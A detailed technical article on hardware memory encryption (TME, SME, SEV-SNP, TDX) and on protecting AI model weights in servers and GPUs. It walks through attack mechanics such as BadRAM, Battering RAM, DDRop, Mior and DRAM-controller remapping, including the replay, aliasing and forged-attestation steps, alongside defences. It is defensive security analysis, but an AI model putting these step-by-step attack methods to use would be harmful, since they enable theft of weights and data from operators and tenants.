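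An intruder who can connect to a server's web or remote-login service can usually make it sign something as often as they like, without an account. On a busy AI server, the constant flow of weights and other data also tends to push everything else out of the cache and onto the bus. A skilled and patient intruder might therefore recover the server's signing key and use it to impersonate the server to its administrators. It is unclear whether this would work in practice, because Lee, Chuang, Yuan and their colleagues all studied enclaves or confidential VMs.

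The weights are much safer. A listener who records the server loading the full model gets ciphertext of unpredictable data, and recording another load at the same addresses only yields the same ciphertext. Forged attestation is not a concern, since TME and SME don't provide attestation. The main danger is unencrypted memory. With TME bypass on, or with SME's unencrypted bounce buffers, a listener can read any plaintext that crosses the observed channel.

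### The dispute over scope

Intel and AMD consider interposer attacks out of scope, so neither treats them as a flaw it has to fix. AMD refers readers to a table in its SEV-SNP technical paper for details.

The companies held this position before TEE.fail. Intel's announcement repeats an earlier statement, and Keysight notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

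Critics object that customers often buy confidential computing to protect their data from people who have physical access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the purpose of confidential computing as separating the company that runs a chip from whoever controls the data on it, so that a cloud provider can't see what its customers compute. A cloud provider can open its own servers. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain networks that let anyone join from anywhere with a valid attestation statement. Some of those projects had dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, but that position is hard to maintain now that hobbyists can build the device for under $1,000.

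The critics have the better argument when the customer doesn't know the operator. A scope statement in a technical paper is little help to a customer whose software can check only that a signature is valid, not who can open the case. A large cloud company with guarded buildings and background checks comes close to the conditions that Intel and AMD assume. A small firm renting out GPUs from a shared building may not, and the owner of the weights should ask about its physical security before relying on attestation.

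A quick fix is unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine of existing processors with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for new hardware, given how much the original SGX design reduced performance.

AMD's statement does not mention SME, so it does not retract the white paper's claim of strong protection against snooping. That claim is reasonable for model weights but overstates the protection for a server's signing keys.

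## Devices that alter memory traffic

An attacker who can change what the DIMMs store or return doesn't have to break the encryption. The processor decrypts whatever comes back from memory, and AES-XTS provides no way to tell whether a line is the latest version. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers exploited this in three attacks, BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop, using equipment costing $10 to $159. All three targeted enclaves and confidential VMs, but plain TME and SME have the same weakness.

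### Two ways to bring back old data

Asad and colleagues list four ways a hypervisor could interfere with a VM under AMD's early SEV without knowing the VM's key: swapping the page behind an address, restoring old ciphertext, mapping two of the VM's addresses to one page, and writing random bytes. SEV-SNP's ownership table stops software from doing this, but the check happens inside the processor. An attacker who controls the hardware beyond the memory controller can still use **aliasing**, which makes two physical addresses map to the same place in DRAM, and **replay**, which puts old ciphertext back where it came from or stops new ciphertext from replacing it.

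Suppose addresses 1000 and 9000 map to the same line of DRAM. A victim's program uses 1000, and the attacker's software uses 9000. In the table below, E₁₀₀₀ and D₁₀₀₀ stand for encryption and decryption with address 1000 in the tweak.

| Step | Event | Line in DRAM | Result of the read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Victim writes V at 1000 | c₁ = E₁₀₀₀(V) | – |
| 2 | Attacker reads 9000 | c₁ | G = D₉₀₀₀(c₁), which looks random |
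| 3 | Victim writes W at 1000 | c₂ = E₁₀₀₀(W) | – |
| 4 | Attacker writes G at 9000 | E₉₀₀₀(G) = c₁ | – |
| 5 | Victim reads 1000 | c₁ | D₁₀₀₀(c₁) = V |

In step 2 the attacker learns nothing about V, because the engine decrypts the line with the wrong tweak. But encryption reverses decryption, so writing the same garbage back in step 4 recreates c₁ exactly. The victim's read in step 5 uses the right key and address, so the old value decrypts correctly. The attack also works if the two addresses use different keys, since the attacker only needs step 4 to restore the original ciphertext.

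A device that suppresses the write in step 3 gets the same result without an alias. The line still holds c₁, so the victim reads V. Either way, the victim's line must have left the processor's cache before step 5, because a read that hits the cache never reaches DRAM.

How much an attacker gains depends on what the software does with the stale value. According to AMD's SEV-SNP technical paper, integrity attacks don't compromise a VM until its software uses the wrong data, and the software's behavior is then hard to predict. The paper also notes that replay works better when the attacker knows what the old data was. In the successful attacks below, the researchers usually knew because they had written it themselves.

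### BadRAM and the checks at startup

Every DIMM carries a chip that reports the module's size and timing to the firmware at startup. BadRAM, an attack that a team from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham published in December 2024, altered that information. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the module as reporting double its actual capacity. Half of the addresses had no memory of their own, so they led to lines that already had an address.

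In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) put the total cost at about $10 and say the attacker needs physical access to the module only once. According to Kaspersky's *BadRAM*, the rest of the attack can then run remotely, and software may be able to rewrite the chip on some modules, which would make physical access unnecessary.

The team used the aliases to break attestation on SEV-SNP, so a VM the attacker had modified could pass as the original. AMD's ownership table did not prevent this, because the attacker reached the protected data through a second address that belonged to the host.

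According to heise online's *BadRAM*, Intel's processors were also affected in principle, but attackers had more options on AMD's EPYC. Intel's firmware already looked for aliases before enabling SGX or TDX. The ownership bit described earlier is another obstacle on TDX, because the hardware keeps it with the line itself, so it is the same whichever address the host uses.

AMD responded with firmware updates that add an alias check to 3rd- and 4th-generation EPYC processors. The check runs at startup and cannot find an alias that appears later. Anyone who relies on SEV-SNP on those processors should require the updated firmware version when verifying an attestation statement.

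### Battering RAM on DDR4

Battering RAM (2025), from much of the same team, used an interposer that leaves memory traffic unchanged while the server starts, then redirects addresses. The researchers say on their website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that this takes "just a flip of a switch". KU Leuven puts the interposer's cost at less than 50 euros.

On Intel, the researchers could read and write an SGX enclave's data in plaintext. On AMD, they got around the BadRAM fix and could insert backdoors into confidential VMs. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) explains that the attacker bypasses AMD's startup measurements by replaying another confidential VM's state.

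The result on SGX was worse because the server version of SGX encrypts all enclaves with one key. Ciphertext from one enclave therefore decrypts correctly in another if it is at the same physical address. An attacker can save a victim's ciphertext, wait until the host assigns that physical page to the attacker's own enclave, and put the ciphertext back. The attacker's code then reads the victim's data. Under SEV-SNP, each VM has its own key, so the victim's ciphertext would decrypt to meaningless data in the attacker's VM.

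Battering RAM works only on DDR4, and the attacker needs both control of the host's software and physical access to the motherboard. Intel's TEE.fail announcement describes the attack as specific to 3rd-generation Xeon platforms. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDR5's redesigned command bus makes this kind of aliasing impractical. Older machines will remain vulnerable, since AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) rules out any mitigation because the company considers the attack out of scope.

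### What Intel's integrity tag catches

Some Intel processors can store an authentication tag with every cache line. The memory controller computes the tag when it writes the line, recomputes it on a read, and reports an error if the two differ. TDX runs in **cryptographic integrity** mode when it uses these tags. The default mode, **logical integrity**, has the ownership bit but no tag.

Intel's paper on confidential computing lists what goes into the tag:

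```
tag = MAC_K(ciphertext, tweak, ownership bit, poison bit)
```

MAC_K is a function based on SHA-3 that nobody can compute without the key K. The poison bit marks a line known to contain an error. Including the tweak ties the tag to the line's address and, because each KeyID has its own tweak key, to one VM's key. A line copied from another address or written under another VM's key therefore fails the check.

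The tag is short. Intel's paper variously gives its length as 28 and 29 bits, while Intel's specification requires at least 29. With 29 bits, a random forgery passes on average once in 2^29 (about 537 million) tries, which would take an attacker 17 years at one try per second. Failed attempts are also conspicuous, because if Intel's TDX software itself reads a line that fails the check, the processor shuts down the mode that TDX depends on.

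A replay attack does not require forging a tag. Suppose a line once held ciphertext c₁ with tag t₁ and now holds c₂ with t₂. If an attacker restores c₁ and t₁ together, the controller recomputes t₁, finds a match and accepts the line, because it produced that pair itself for the same address and under the same key. Apart from the ciphertext, no input to the tag changes between writes, so the controller cannot detect that the pair is old. Dropping a write has the same effect, since it leaves the old ciphertext and tag in place.

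Against physical attacks, Intel's paper claims no integrity protection in logical mode, "partial" integrity protection in cryptographic mode, and no replay protection in either. Cryptographic mode improves protection against Rowhammer, an attack in which software flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows.

The tags occupy DRAM space that normally holds error-correction codes, so they use no extra bandwidth or ordinary memory. This weakens error correction, which matters to an operator with thousands of DIMMs.

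Intel's specification does not allow the tags for TME's single key, so only pages under other KeyIDs can have them. Bits 1 and 3 of register 981H show whether the processor supports the tags with 128-bit and 256-bit encryption respectively, and bits 49 and 51 of register 982H show whether the firmware allows them. The earlier example value 0x4003400000023 permits only 256-bit encryption without tags, and 0x8003400000023 would permit only 256-bit encryption with tags.

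An operating system could put all its pages under a KeyID with integrity checking. Linux leaves them on KeyID 0, so an ordinary AI server doesn't benefit from integrity checking. De Meulemeester and Wilke list tags and ownership bits as defenses for Intel's SGX and TDX, but not for AMD.

### DDRop on DDR5

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, makes a DIMM discard chosen writes without any error reaching the processor. The researchers say it is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The device runs at the memory's normal speed, so it doesn't cause the unexplained slowdown that was the warning sign for earlier DDR5 interposers.

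De Meulemeester and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and has physical access to the machine once. Installing the device takes minutes, and the attacker does everything after that in software.

The attack on TDX targets page tables. Intel's TDX software keeps each confidential VM's page tables encrypted under that VM's key, so the hypervisor can't edit them. When a VM needs a new table, the software first fills a page with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier. This ciphertext decrypts to page-table entries the attacker chose, which let the attacker's VM reach any physical address in the server. The researchers report that this step works every time.

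Access to another VM's memory address is not enough to read its data, because each VM uses a different key. The researchers got around this using the debug flag, a normally disabled bit in each VM's control data that allows the host to inspect the VM's memory. If the attacker's VM overwrites the victim's control data, the new contents decrypt to noise under the victim's key, so the debug flag has a 50% chance of being set. An attacker therefore needs two attempts on average. The host then reads the victim's memory in plaintext through the debug interface and restores the original ciphertext, leaving the victim running with its attestation status unchanged.

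Cryptographic integrity stops this, because the attacker's writes carry a tag made under the wrong key. It does not stop attackers from tampering with their own VM. When a TDX VM starts, Intel's software records a measurement of the VM's initial contents, which later goes into the attestation statement. The researchers started a VM they controlled and replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate workload. The tags were valid because all the data involved was under that VM's own key.

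| Result on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a victim VM's memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Switching a victim VM to debug mode | Shown, with a 50% chance per attempt | Not shown |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own VM | Shown | Shown |

The forged measurement is the most serious result for the owner of model weights. Like the attestation keys stolen in TEE.fail, it could lead the owner's software to release the decryption key, here to a VM that the attacker has backdoored. Cryptographic integrity is worth enabling on a host with several tenants, but it does not justify trusting an operator who may have tampered with the machine.

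De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on AMD SEV-SNP by making them use stale data, which is possible because AMD's encryption does not ensure freshness. They claim forged attestation only for Intel TDX.

### Counters and the tree that protects them

To detect old data, the processor needs something that changes with every write. The usual choice is a counter n for each line, which the tag then includes:

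```
tag = MAC_K(ciphertext, tweak, n)
```

If the line is at its eighth version and an attacker restores the seventh, the controller computes the tag with n = 8 and finds a mismatch. Using the counter in the encryption too makes repeated data look different each time, which defeats the dictionary attack described in the previous section. Intel's early enclaves had both properties.

Storing the counters is difficult. A server with 2 TB of DRAM has about 34 billion cache lines, and at seven bytes each, their counters take up about 240 GB, far too much to fit on the processor chip. If the counters are kept in DRAM, an attacker could replay a counter along with its line. The counters therefore need their own counters, and those need counters too, until the last group is small enough to stay on the chip. This structure is a kind of **hash tree**. Each level authenticates the one below, so an attacker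 who rolls back a line also has to roll back every level above it, including the one on the chip, which they can't reach.

Here are the sizes for that server if each 64-byte line of the tree holds eight counters and a tag:

| Level | Size |
|---|---|
| 1 (one counter for each data line) | 256 GB |
| 2 (one counter for each line of level 1) | 32 GB |
| 3 | 4 GB |
| 4–9 together | Under 0.6 GB |
| On the chip | Under 2 KB |

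The tree takes up about 293 GB, or 14% of the memory. If the tags for the data lines can't use the error-correction space, they take another 256 GB.

The amount of extra memory traffic depends on how a program uses memory. A read from a random address may require nine more reads, one per level of the tree, when none of the counters are in a cache. Reading weights in order adds only about one-seventh to the traffic because eight neighboring lines share a line of counters. Writes also have to update the tree. Databases and other programs that access scattered addresses would lose the most bandwidth, and a processor maker has to design for them too.

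Some proposals flatten the tree by packing more, smaller counters into each line. With 64 per line, the same server would need about 33 GB of counters in five levels. But smaller counters overflow sooner, and the processor must then re-encrypt all the lines they cover.

The 2022 SecDDR design adds a little logic to the memory module's error-correction chip so that the module and the processor can keep matching counts of the messages between them, without an integrity tree. A dropped or replayed message would make the counts differ. This looks like the most practical idea for large servers, but it needs new memory chips and processors, and their makers would have to agree on a standard.

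Another option is to build the memory into the processor's package, which leaves no slot for an interposer. De Meulemeester and Wilke consider this countermeasure sound but inflexible, because it limits the amount of memory.

Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a server processor that protects the freshness of ordinary DRAM. De Meulemeester and Wilke write that Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned strong cryptography of this kind. An operator buying servers in 2026 should plan to run them without this protection.

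### An interposer on a server with plain TME or SME

No published experiment seems to have tested an active interposer against plain TME or SME, so the following is inferred from how the encryption works.

An intruder with no code on the machine could certainly crash it or corrupt its data. Gaining anything more would be difficult, because the intruder sees only addresses and ciphertext on one memory channel and has to guess which of billions of lines is worth freezing.

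One possible target is a counter of failed logins. The intruder could try passwords over the network, look for a memory line that changes with each attempt, and drop the writes to it to get unlimited guesses. But the counter may never leave the cache, and extra guesses are useless against a long random key. Another possible target is the list of people allowed to log in. If an administrator removed someone from the list, a dropped write could leave the old version in memory for a while. An intruder who already held that person's credentials might then get in.

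The intruder could also corrupt a model's weights by dropping writes while a server loads a new version over the old one, which would leave pieces of the old version in place. With 16 channels, about one line in 16 would be out of date. This would not let the intruder steal the model or choose its behavior, though it might partly undo a correction to it. A simple defense is to hash the weights in GPU memory, where the interposer can't alter them, and compare the result with a known value.

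An ordinary user account changes the situation completely, because plain TME and SME encrypt every program's memory with the same key. The argument resembles the one for SGX:

1. A program that holds model weights releases a page, and its ciphertext remains in DRAM.
2. Linux writes zeros over the page before giving it to the intruder's program.
3. The interposer drops those writes.
4. The intruder's program reads the page. The key and the address are both right, so the engine returns the weights in plaintext.

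This would bypass the separation between users even if the operating system had no flaws. But the zeros would have to reach DRAM instead of staying in the cache, and the intruder could not easily choose which page to receive. If a 16-channel server spreads lines evenly across its channels, one device would expose only about four of the 64 lines in each page.

Page tables are a more worrying target. If Linux reused one of the intruder's old pages for a new page table, and the interposer preserved what the intruder had written there, the intruder's program could access any address in the machine's memory. The processor would then decrypt whatever the program read, from every memory channel. One preserved cache line might be enough, because it holds eight page-table entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues did much the same to TDX, which protects its page tables more carefully than Linux does.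 Mistakes would probably crash the server, and a working attack might take months to develop. Still, an operator should not rely on plain TME or SME to stop someone who has a login and can install an active interposer.

Separate keys would help a little. With TME-MK, or a confidential VM for each user, leftover data from one VM decrypts to noise in another. Pages that VMs share with the hypervisor would still be exposed.

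People with both kinds of access include staff of shared research clusters and technicians working with an outside accomplice. Many of them would find it simpler to use a malicious device in a PCIe slot than an interposer. For most companies, theft of a disk or memory module is still the more likely danger.

### Seals, inspections and proof of location

Since current processors can't detect replay, the remaining remedies are ways of keeping interposers out of the server or finding them afterwards.

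Sealed cases are cheap and worth having. Numbered seals and a switch that logs each opening help the operator identify which machines to examine, though they won't stop anyone from opening a case. They work poorly against maintenance staff, who have a reason to break the seal, and they can't reveal tampering that took place before the operator installed them.

Operators can also inspect the memory modules directly, ideally on delivery and after every repair. An interposer adds a visible board, so someone with a photograph of the original installation has a good chance of spotting it. To guard against BadRAM, operators can compare the capacity the firmware reports with the one on the module's label, and can buy modules whose configuration chip is locked against rewriting.

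Inspection is less effective against a module with the switches built in. De Meulemeester and colleagues list modified modules and interposers planted in transit among the ways to deliver their attack. Guarding against these requires supply-chain control, which in practice means buying from the manufacturer or an authorized seller, recording serial numbers, and keeping spare modules under lock. A company that buys second-hand memory for servers holding valuable weights is taking a risk to save a small part of the machine's price.

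A customer who rents a server can do none of this and has to rely on the operator. **Proof of location** at least establishes who the operator is. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The customer checks that the identifier in the attestation statement matches one in a certificate. A statement from an attacker's own machine fails this check, even if the attacker has extracted the machine's attestation key, because Intel's or AMD's certificate ties that key to the processor.

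*TEE Anchor* compares the idea with several alternatives:

| Mechanism | Who vouches for the machine | Processors or technologies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | Cloud provider, with a key from AMD | SEV-SNP | Meant for cloud providers |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | Machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Cloud provider, through a separate security module (TPM) | Confidential VMs | Slower, with the TPM's own weaknesses |
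| Proof of Cloud | Several organizations with a shared registry | Machines with a unique processor identifier | Costly registration and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Depends on that organization's physical security |

Speed is not an obstacle. In tests on rented cloud machines, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to checking a TDX or SGX statement.

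However, the name "proof of location" is too strong, because most of these mechanisms prove who manages a machine but not that nobody has opened it. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes from its threat model attackers who can reach the organization's own machines and hardware altered before delivery. If a technician at a reputable data center installed DDRop, the forged statement would come from a properly certified processor and pass. Legal orders are another gap, since De Meulemeester and colleagues also list access compelled by law enforcement.

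It makes sense for customers with weights on rented confidential VMs to require proof of who manages the machine and to ask that company how it controls repairs and deliveries. Of the mechanisms above, Intel's ownership endorsements and AMD's VLEK are the natural starting points because the processor makers support them. A customer renting a server with plain TME or SME has no attestation statement to match against a certificate, so must rely on the contract and audits.

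## What privileged software and devices can still read

The encryption engine decrypts data for every read request that reaches the memory controller, whether it comes from the program that owns the data, an intruder's kernel module or a network card. An attacker who controls a server's software can therefore read decrypted data without stealing the memory modules or attaching anything to them.

The encryption engine cannot distinguish a legitimate request from an attacker's, because a request carries a physical address, and sometimes a KeyID or C-bit, but no information about its purpose. Page tables must block unwanted reads by programs before they reach the engine, and the IOMMU must do the same for devices. If an attacker gets past these checks, memory encryption does not stop the read.

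### Four ways to read a page of weights

Suppose a program on a server with TME or TSME keeps 2,048 bfloat16 weights in one 4 KB page. The program's page table maps a virtual address to the page's physical address, and the program gets plaintext when it reads the page through that virtual address.

The kernel can read the same page through a different virtual address, because Linux normally keeps all ordinary memory mapped in the kernel's address space. Both addresses map to the same physical address, so the engine uses the same key and tweak, and the kernel gets the decrypted weights too. On a typical Linux server, the root user can also read any program's memory with a debugger, without writing kernel code.

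A device using DMA bypasses the program's page table and sends an address over the PCIe link. The memory controller decrypts the page for the device as well.

| Reader | What could stop the read | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Its page table | All 2,048 weights |
| The kernel, or an administrator with root access | Nothing in the encryption hardware | All 2,048 weights |
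| A device using DMA | The IOMMU, if it is translating addresses | All 2,048 weights |
| A thief with one module from a 16-channel server | Locks and guards | About four of the page's 64 cache lines, as ciphertext |

Linux's documentation is consistent with this, since it presents SME as a way to protect DRAM from physical attacks.

### Malicious devices

AI servers depend on DMA, which GPUs use to fetch weights. Many clusters also use RDMA, a form of DMA in which a network card lets another machine read chosen parts of host memory in plaintext.

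An attacker could put a specially built card in a PCIe slot or take over the firmware of a card already there. The IOMMU can confine each device to the pages the operating system assigned to it. With the kernel option `iommu=pt`, most devices use physical addresses directly, so a malicious one can copy all of memory in plaintext. An operator who worries about tampering should leave IOMMU translation on and measure its effect on performance. Many servers also have a firmware option that blocks DMA during startup, before the operating system configures the IOMMU.

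Under SME, a device that omits the C-bit gets ciphertext, but a malicious device can set the bit itself and get plaintext unless the IOMMU prevents it. Separate keys also don't protect a VM from a hostile hypervisor. Intel allows KeyIDs in the IOMMU's tables, so the hypervisor can give a device decrypted access to the VM's page.

### Copies that leave memory as plaintext

When the kernel saves a page to disk, the disk controller reads it by DMA and receives plaintext, so the saved copy needs its own protection. Saving the ciphertext would be useless, because it decrypts only at its original address and only until the key changes.

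| Copy | What it may contain | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Program memory that Linux moved to disk when DRAM ran short | Turn swap off, or encrypt it with a random key made at each boot |
| Hibernation file | Most of the memory in use | Disable hibernation, or encrypt the disk with a key that the server doesn't store |
| Kernel crash dump | Kernel memory, and program memory unless the dump tool leaves it out | Filter the dump, encrypt its disk and limit who can read it |
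| Core dump of one program | That program's memory, including any weights | Turn core dumps off for programs that hold weights |
| VM snapshot | All of the VM's memory | Encrypt the snapshot and limit who can create or copy it |

If a program maps a weight file into memory, Linux can discard those pages when it needs space and read them from the file again later, instead of writing them to swap. Optimizer state has no such file behind it, so Linux has to write it to swap when it needs that space. The same is true of weights a program copied into its own buffers, unless it has locked them in memory.

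Filtering crash dumps is worth the small effort, because administrators often send dumps to a software vendor for diagnosis, and disk encryption doesn't protect the copies they send. Linux's `makedumpfile` can leave out program memory and the file cache, which removes nearly all the weights and makes the dump much smaller. Disk keys may remain, because they are in the kernel's own memory.

Kaplan and colleagues name LUKS (Linux) and BitLocker (Windows) as technologies that protect data on disks. Like memory encryption, both decrypt data for any permitted reader while the machine is running, so file permissions have to keep ordinary users from reading a core dump.

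Training software also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state. If a company secures its swap space but leaves checkpoints readable on a shared drive, an attacker with access to the drive can still copy the weights, and more easily than from swap.

### AMD's claim about rogue administrators

Kaplan and colleagues claim in their white paper that encrypting only guest memory would keep a rogue administrator from inspecting it. Under Intel's specification, however, the hypervisor has "full freedom to use any KeyID with any pages", so it can read a guest's page in plaintext.

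AMD's claim and Intel's description can both be true because they make different assumptions about who is reading memory. AMD assumes an administrator who runs a scanning tool that maps memory without the C-bit but can't change the kernel or its page tables. Intel assumes software that controls the page tables, and a KeyID outside the range reserved for TDX.

Intel's assumption is closer to what a rogue administrator can usually do. AMD's example also has a weakness. According to the white paper, the guests need no modification, so they will put their disk and network buffers in encrypted pages. A hypervisor that emulates a disk must read those buffers, so it must be able to map guest pages with the C-bit set. An administrator might only have to use a debugging or snapshot function that relies on the same mapping.

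An operator could make AMD's claim more plausible by allowing only signed kernel modules and using Linux's lockdown mode, which restricts even root from changing the running kernel. But most of the protection would then come from these restrictions on the administrator, and a mistake in them would expose everything, because SME encrypts the whole machine's memory with one key that the host can use.

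The white paper similarly says that with SEV, a malicious cloud administrator couldn't access the data in a hosted VM. That claim is better supported, because SEV gives each VM a key that the hypervisor cannot use.

### What confidential VMs change

If the page of weights belongs to a confidential VM, the host's kernel gets a fixed pattern on Intel and, at most, ciphertext on AMD. An ordinary device can't read the page until the VM copies the data into a shared buffer. (Confidential GPUs work differently, as the next section explains.)

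The VM's own kernel and administrators can still read the weights. So can an intruder who gains root access inside the VM, just as on an ordinary server. A core dump written inside the VM also contains the weights in plaintext.

The host usually stores the VM's disk, so the VM has to encrypt it. The owner can send the disk key after attestation, as *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (Vara Larsen, 2026) describes. According to Kaplan and colleagues, SEV's firmware can also keep memory encrypted in snapshots and while moving a VM to another server, and it releases the VM's key only after authenticating the destination.

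The security of a confidential VM still depends on the processor and the vendor's security software, which is the TDX module on Intel and the security processor's firmware on AMD. The host can also shut the VM down at any time.

### Mior

*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack of the same name, developed by a team at ETH Zurich, that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge its attestation. The attack doesn't break AES or find any memory key.

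SEV-SNP records the owner of each page in the Reverse Map Table, which AMD's security processor initializes at startup. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers redirected the security processor's writes to a graphics card's memory. They chose a graphics card because they believed the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the correct values. Startup finished without an error, but part of the real table in DRAM remained uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself.

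The hypervisor could then rewrite the table. The team switched on debugging for a VM that had it disabled, which let them read and change the VM's data through the security processor's debug functions. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In another test, they gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation statements described the wrong software. Ciphertext hiding was on during both tests and did not stop either attack.

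The attack is "software-only" in that it requires no tampering with the DIMMs or the processor. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS and have a PCIe device such as a graphics card. A dishonest cloud operator could easily meet these requirements, though an outsider would find it hard, and every GPU server already has suitable devices. The researchers argue that the attack falls within AMD's threat model because SEV-SNP isn't supposed to trust the BIOS.

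The researchers tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected, but had no such machine whose BIOS they could change. AMD lists a firmware fix dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December. Customers have to get the update from their server maker. An owner of model weights should wait for that update before trusting a host's SEV-SNP attestation, and then reject attestations from older firmware.

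The fix may not end the problem. Some of the same researchers corrupted the ownership table in two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, and they say Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes the problem to a gap between security requirements and the performance-oriented design of the links inside the processor. Mior changes nothing for plain SME or TSME, where the host can already read everything.

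A team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Skyfall the same week, an attack that instead reads plaintext from inside the processor. *SKYFALL* explains that AMD's cache uses a short hash of an address to guess where the data is, and that different addresses can have the same hash. The attacker picks an address whose hash matches that of secret data left in the cache, and the processor briefly selects the wrong entry before checking the full address. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM this way, although they had modified the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. Memory encryption can't prevent this, because caches hold plaintext.

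### The August 2026 research on DRAM controllers

InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (August 2026) reports on Christopher Domas's *skitter-creek-bath-salts* (2026), a tool that reads protected memory by changing the memory controller's settings. The article says that the tool requires kernel privileges, although its opening paragraph says that it works from "unprivileged software". AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) also says that the attacker must already have root or administrator access.

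The tool exploits the last step in finding data, when the memory controller turns a physical address into a DRAM location, including a bank and a row within it. The processor checks permissions before this step, using the physical address, so an attacker who changes how the controller calculates the location can make a permitted address lead to protected data.

For example, suppose an address has one bank bit, b, and one row bit, r. Normally the controller uses them unchanged, so the protected address with b = 0 and r = 1 maps to bank 0, row 1. The attacker switches on a setting that makes the controller compute the bank as b ⊕ r. Now the address with b = 1 and r = 1 maps to that location, because 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The processor checks only this second address, which the attacker is allowed to use.

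Real controllers combine many more bits, but the calculation still consists of XORs, so a matrix of zeros and ones can describe it. If M is the normal matrix, M′ the altered one and p the protected address, the attacker needs an address a for which

```
M′·a = M·p,   so   a = M′⁻¹·M·p
```

Domas didn't know either matrix, so he wrote recognizable values under the altered setting, restored the normal one, and searched for where the values appeared. He used a solver to work out the combined transformation from these pairs of addresses, then used the transformation to read memory belonging to the security processor and the firmware, which even the kernel can't normally access.

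Domas developed and tested the tool only on AMD's Family 16h processors. AMD's notice covers Families 15h and 16h, which no longer receive security updates. Domas argues that other processors have a similar structure, but he chose Family 16h because it was the last generation whose datasheets described these registers and showed that software couldn't lock them. It is therefore unclear whether the technique works on newer chips.

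The experiment can't show whether encryption limits the attack, because these processors predate SME, which, according to HWCooling, first appeared in EPYC 7001 in 2017. On a newer chip with the same flaw, encryption should stop a simple read. Kaplan and colleagues say the tweak depends on the physical address, so the engine would decrypt the protected data with the tweak for a instead of p and return garbage. This assumes the engine computes the tweak from the address before the controller's final calculation. If it used the resulting DRAM location instead, the tweaks would match, and data encrypted under the same key would decrypt correctly.

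Even if reads returned garbage, the attacker could save it and write it back later to restore old ciphertext, as in the aliasing example in the previous section. BadRAM used only aliases to forge SEV-SNP attestation, an attack that Wilke's dissertation also describes. A software method on a current server processor would therefore seriously threaten confidential VMs. On a server with plain TME or SME, an attacker with the necessary privileges could already read the weights directly.

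## Weights in GPU memory and on the PCIe link

TME and SME do not encrypt the PCIe link that carries model weights to the GPUs or the GPUs' own memory (HBM), where the weights stay while the model runs. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts the link, but this mode requires a confidential VM on the host.

### One shard's path from disk to GPU

Suppose a server loads the 140 GB model from the earlier examples and splits it evenly over eight GPUs, so each GPU gets a shard of 17.5 GB. The disk is encrypted with LUKS, and the host uses TME or SME without confidential VMs. A shard travels like this:

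1. The disk controller writes the encrypted file into host memory by DMA. The memory controller encrypts it a second time on the way to the DIMMs.
2. A processor core removes the disk encryption, using a key that the kernel holds, and writes the plaintext weights back to memory. They reach the DIMMs as AES-XTS ciphertext.
3. The GPU fetches the weights by DMA. The memory controller decrypts them, and they cross the PCIe link as plaintext.
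4. The GPU stores them in HBM as plaintext.
5. If the GPUs exchange weights, plaintext crosses NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs.

Weights that arrive over the network take the same route, with TLS (the usual encryption for network connections) in place of disk encryption.

Some hardware weakens protection in the first steps. A self-encrypting drive decrypts data before sending it, so the drive's own PCIe link carries plaintext too. GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card write directly into GPU memory, so the shard never passes through the DIMMs and TME does not protect it. NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode in the release notes for its confidential computing software.

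In confidential mode, steps 1 and 2 happen inside a confidential VM, whose owner sends it the disk key after attestation. NVIDIA's driver in the VM then encrypts the weights again before they leave the VM's private memory, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. The table compares the two cases for the Hopper GPU generation (including the H100) and its successor, Blackwell (including the B200), on Intel or AMD hosts.

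| Place | TME or SME only | Key holder | Confidential VM and GPU | Key holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Disk encryption | Host's kernel | Disk encryption | VM's kernel |
| Network | TLS | Host's software | TLS | VM's software |
| DIMMs | AES-XTS | Memory controller | AES-XTS, with a key for each VM | Memory controller |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Plaintext | – | AES-GCM | Driver in the VM, and the GPU |
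| HBM | Plaintext | – | Plaintext, behind access controls | – |
| NVLink | Plaintext | – | Plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | The GPUs, on Blackwell |

### Why the PCIe link carries plaintext

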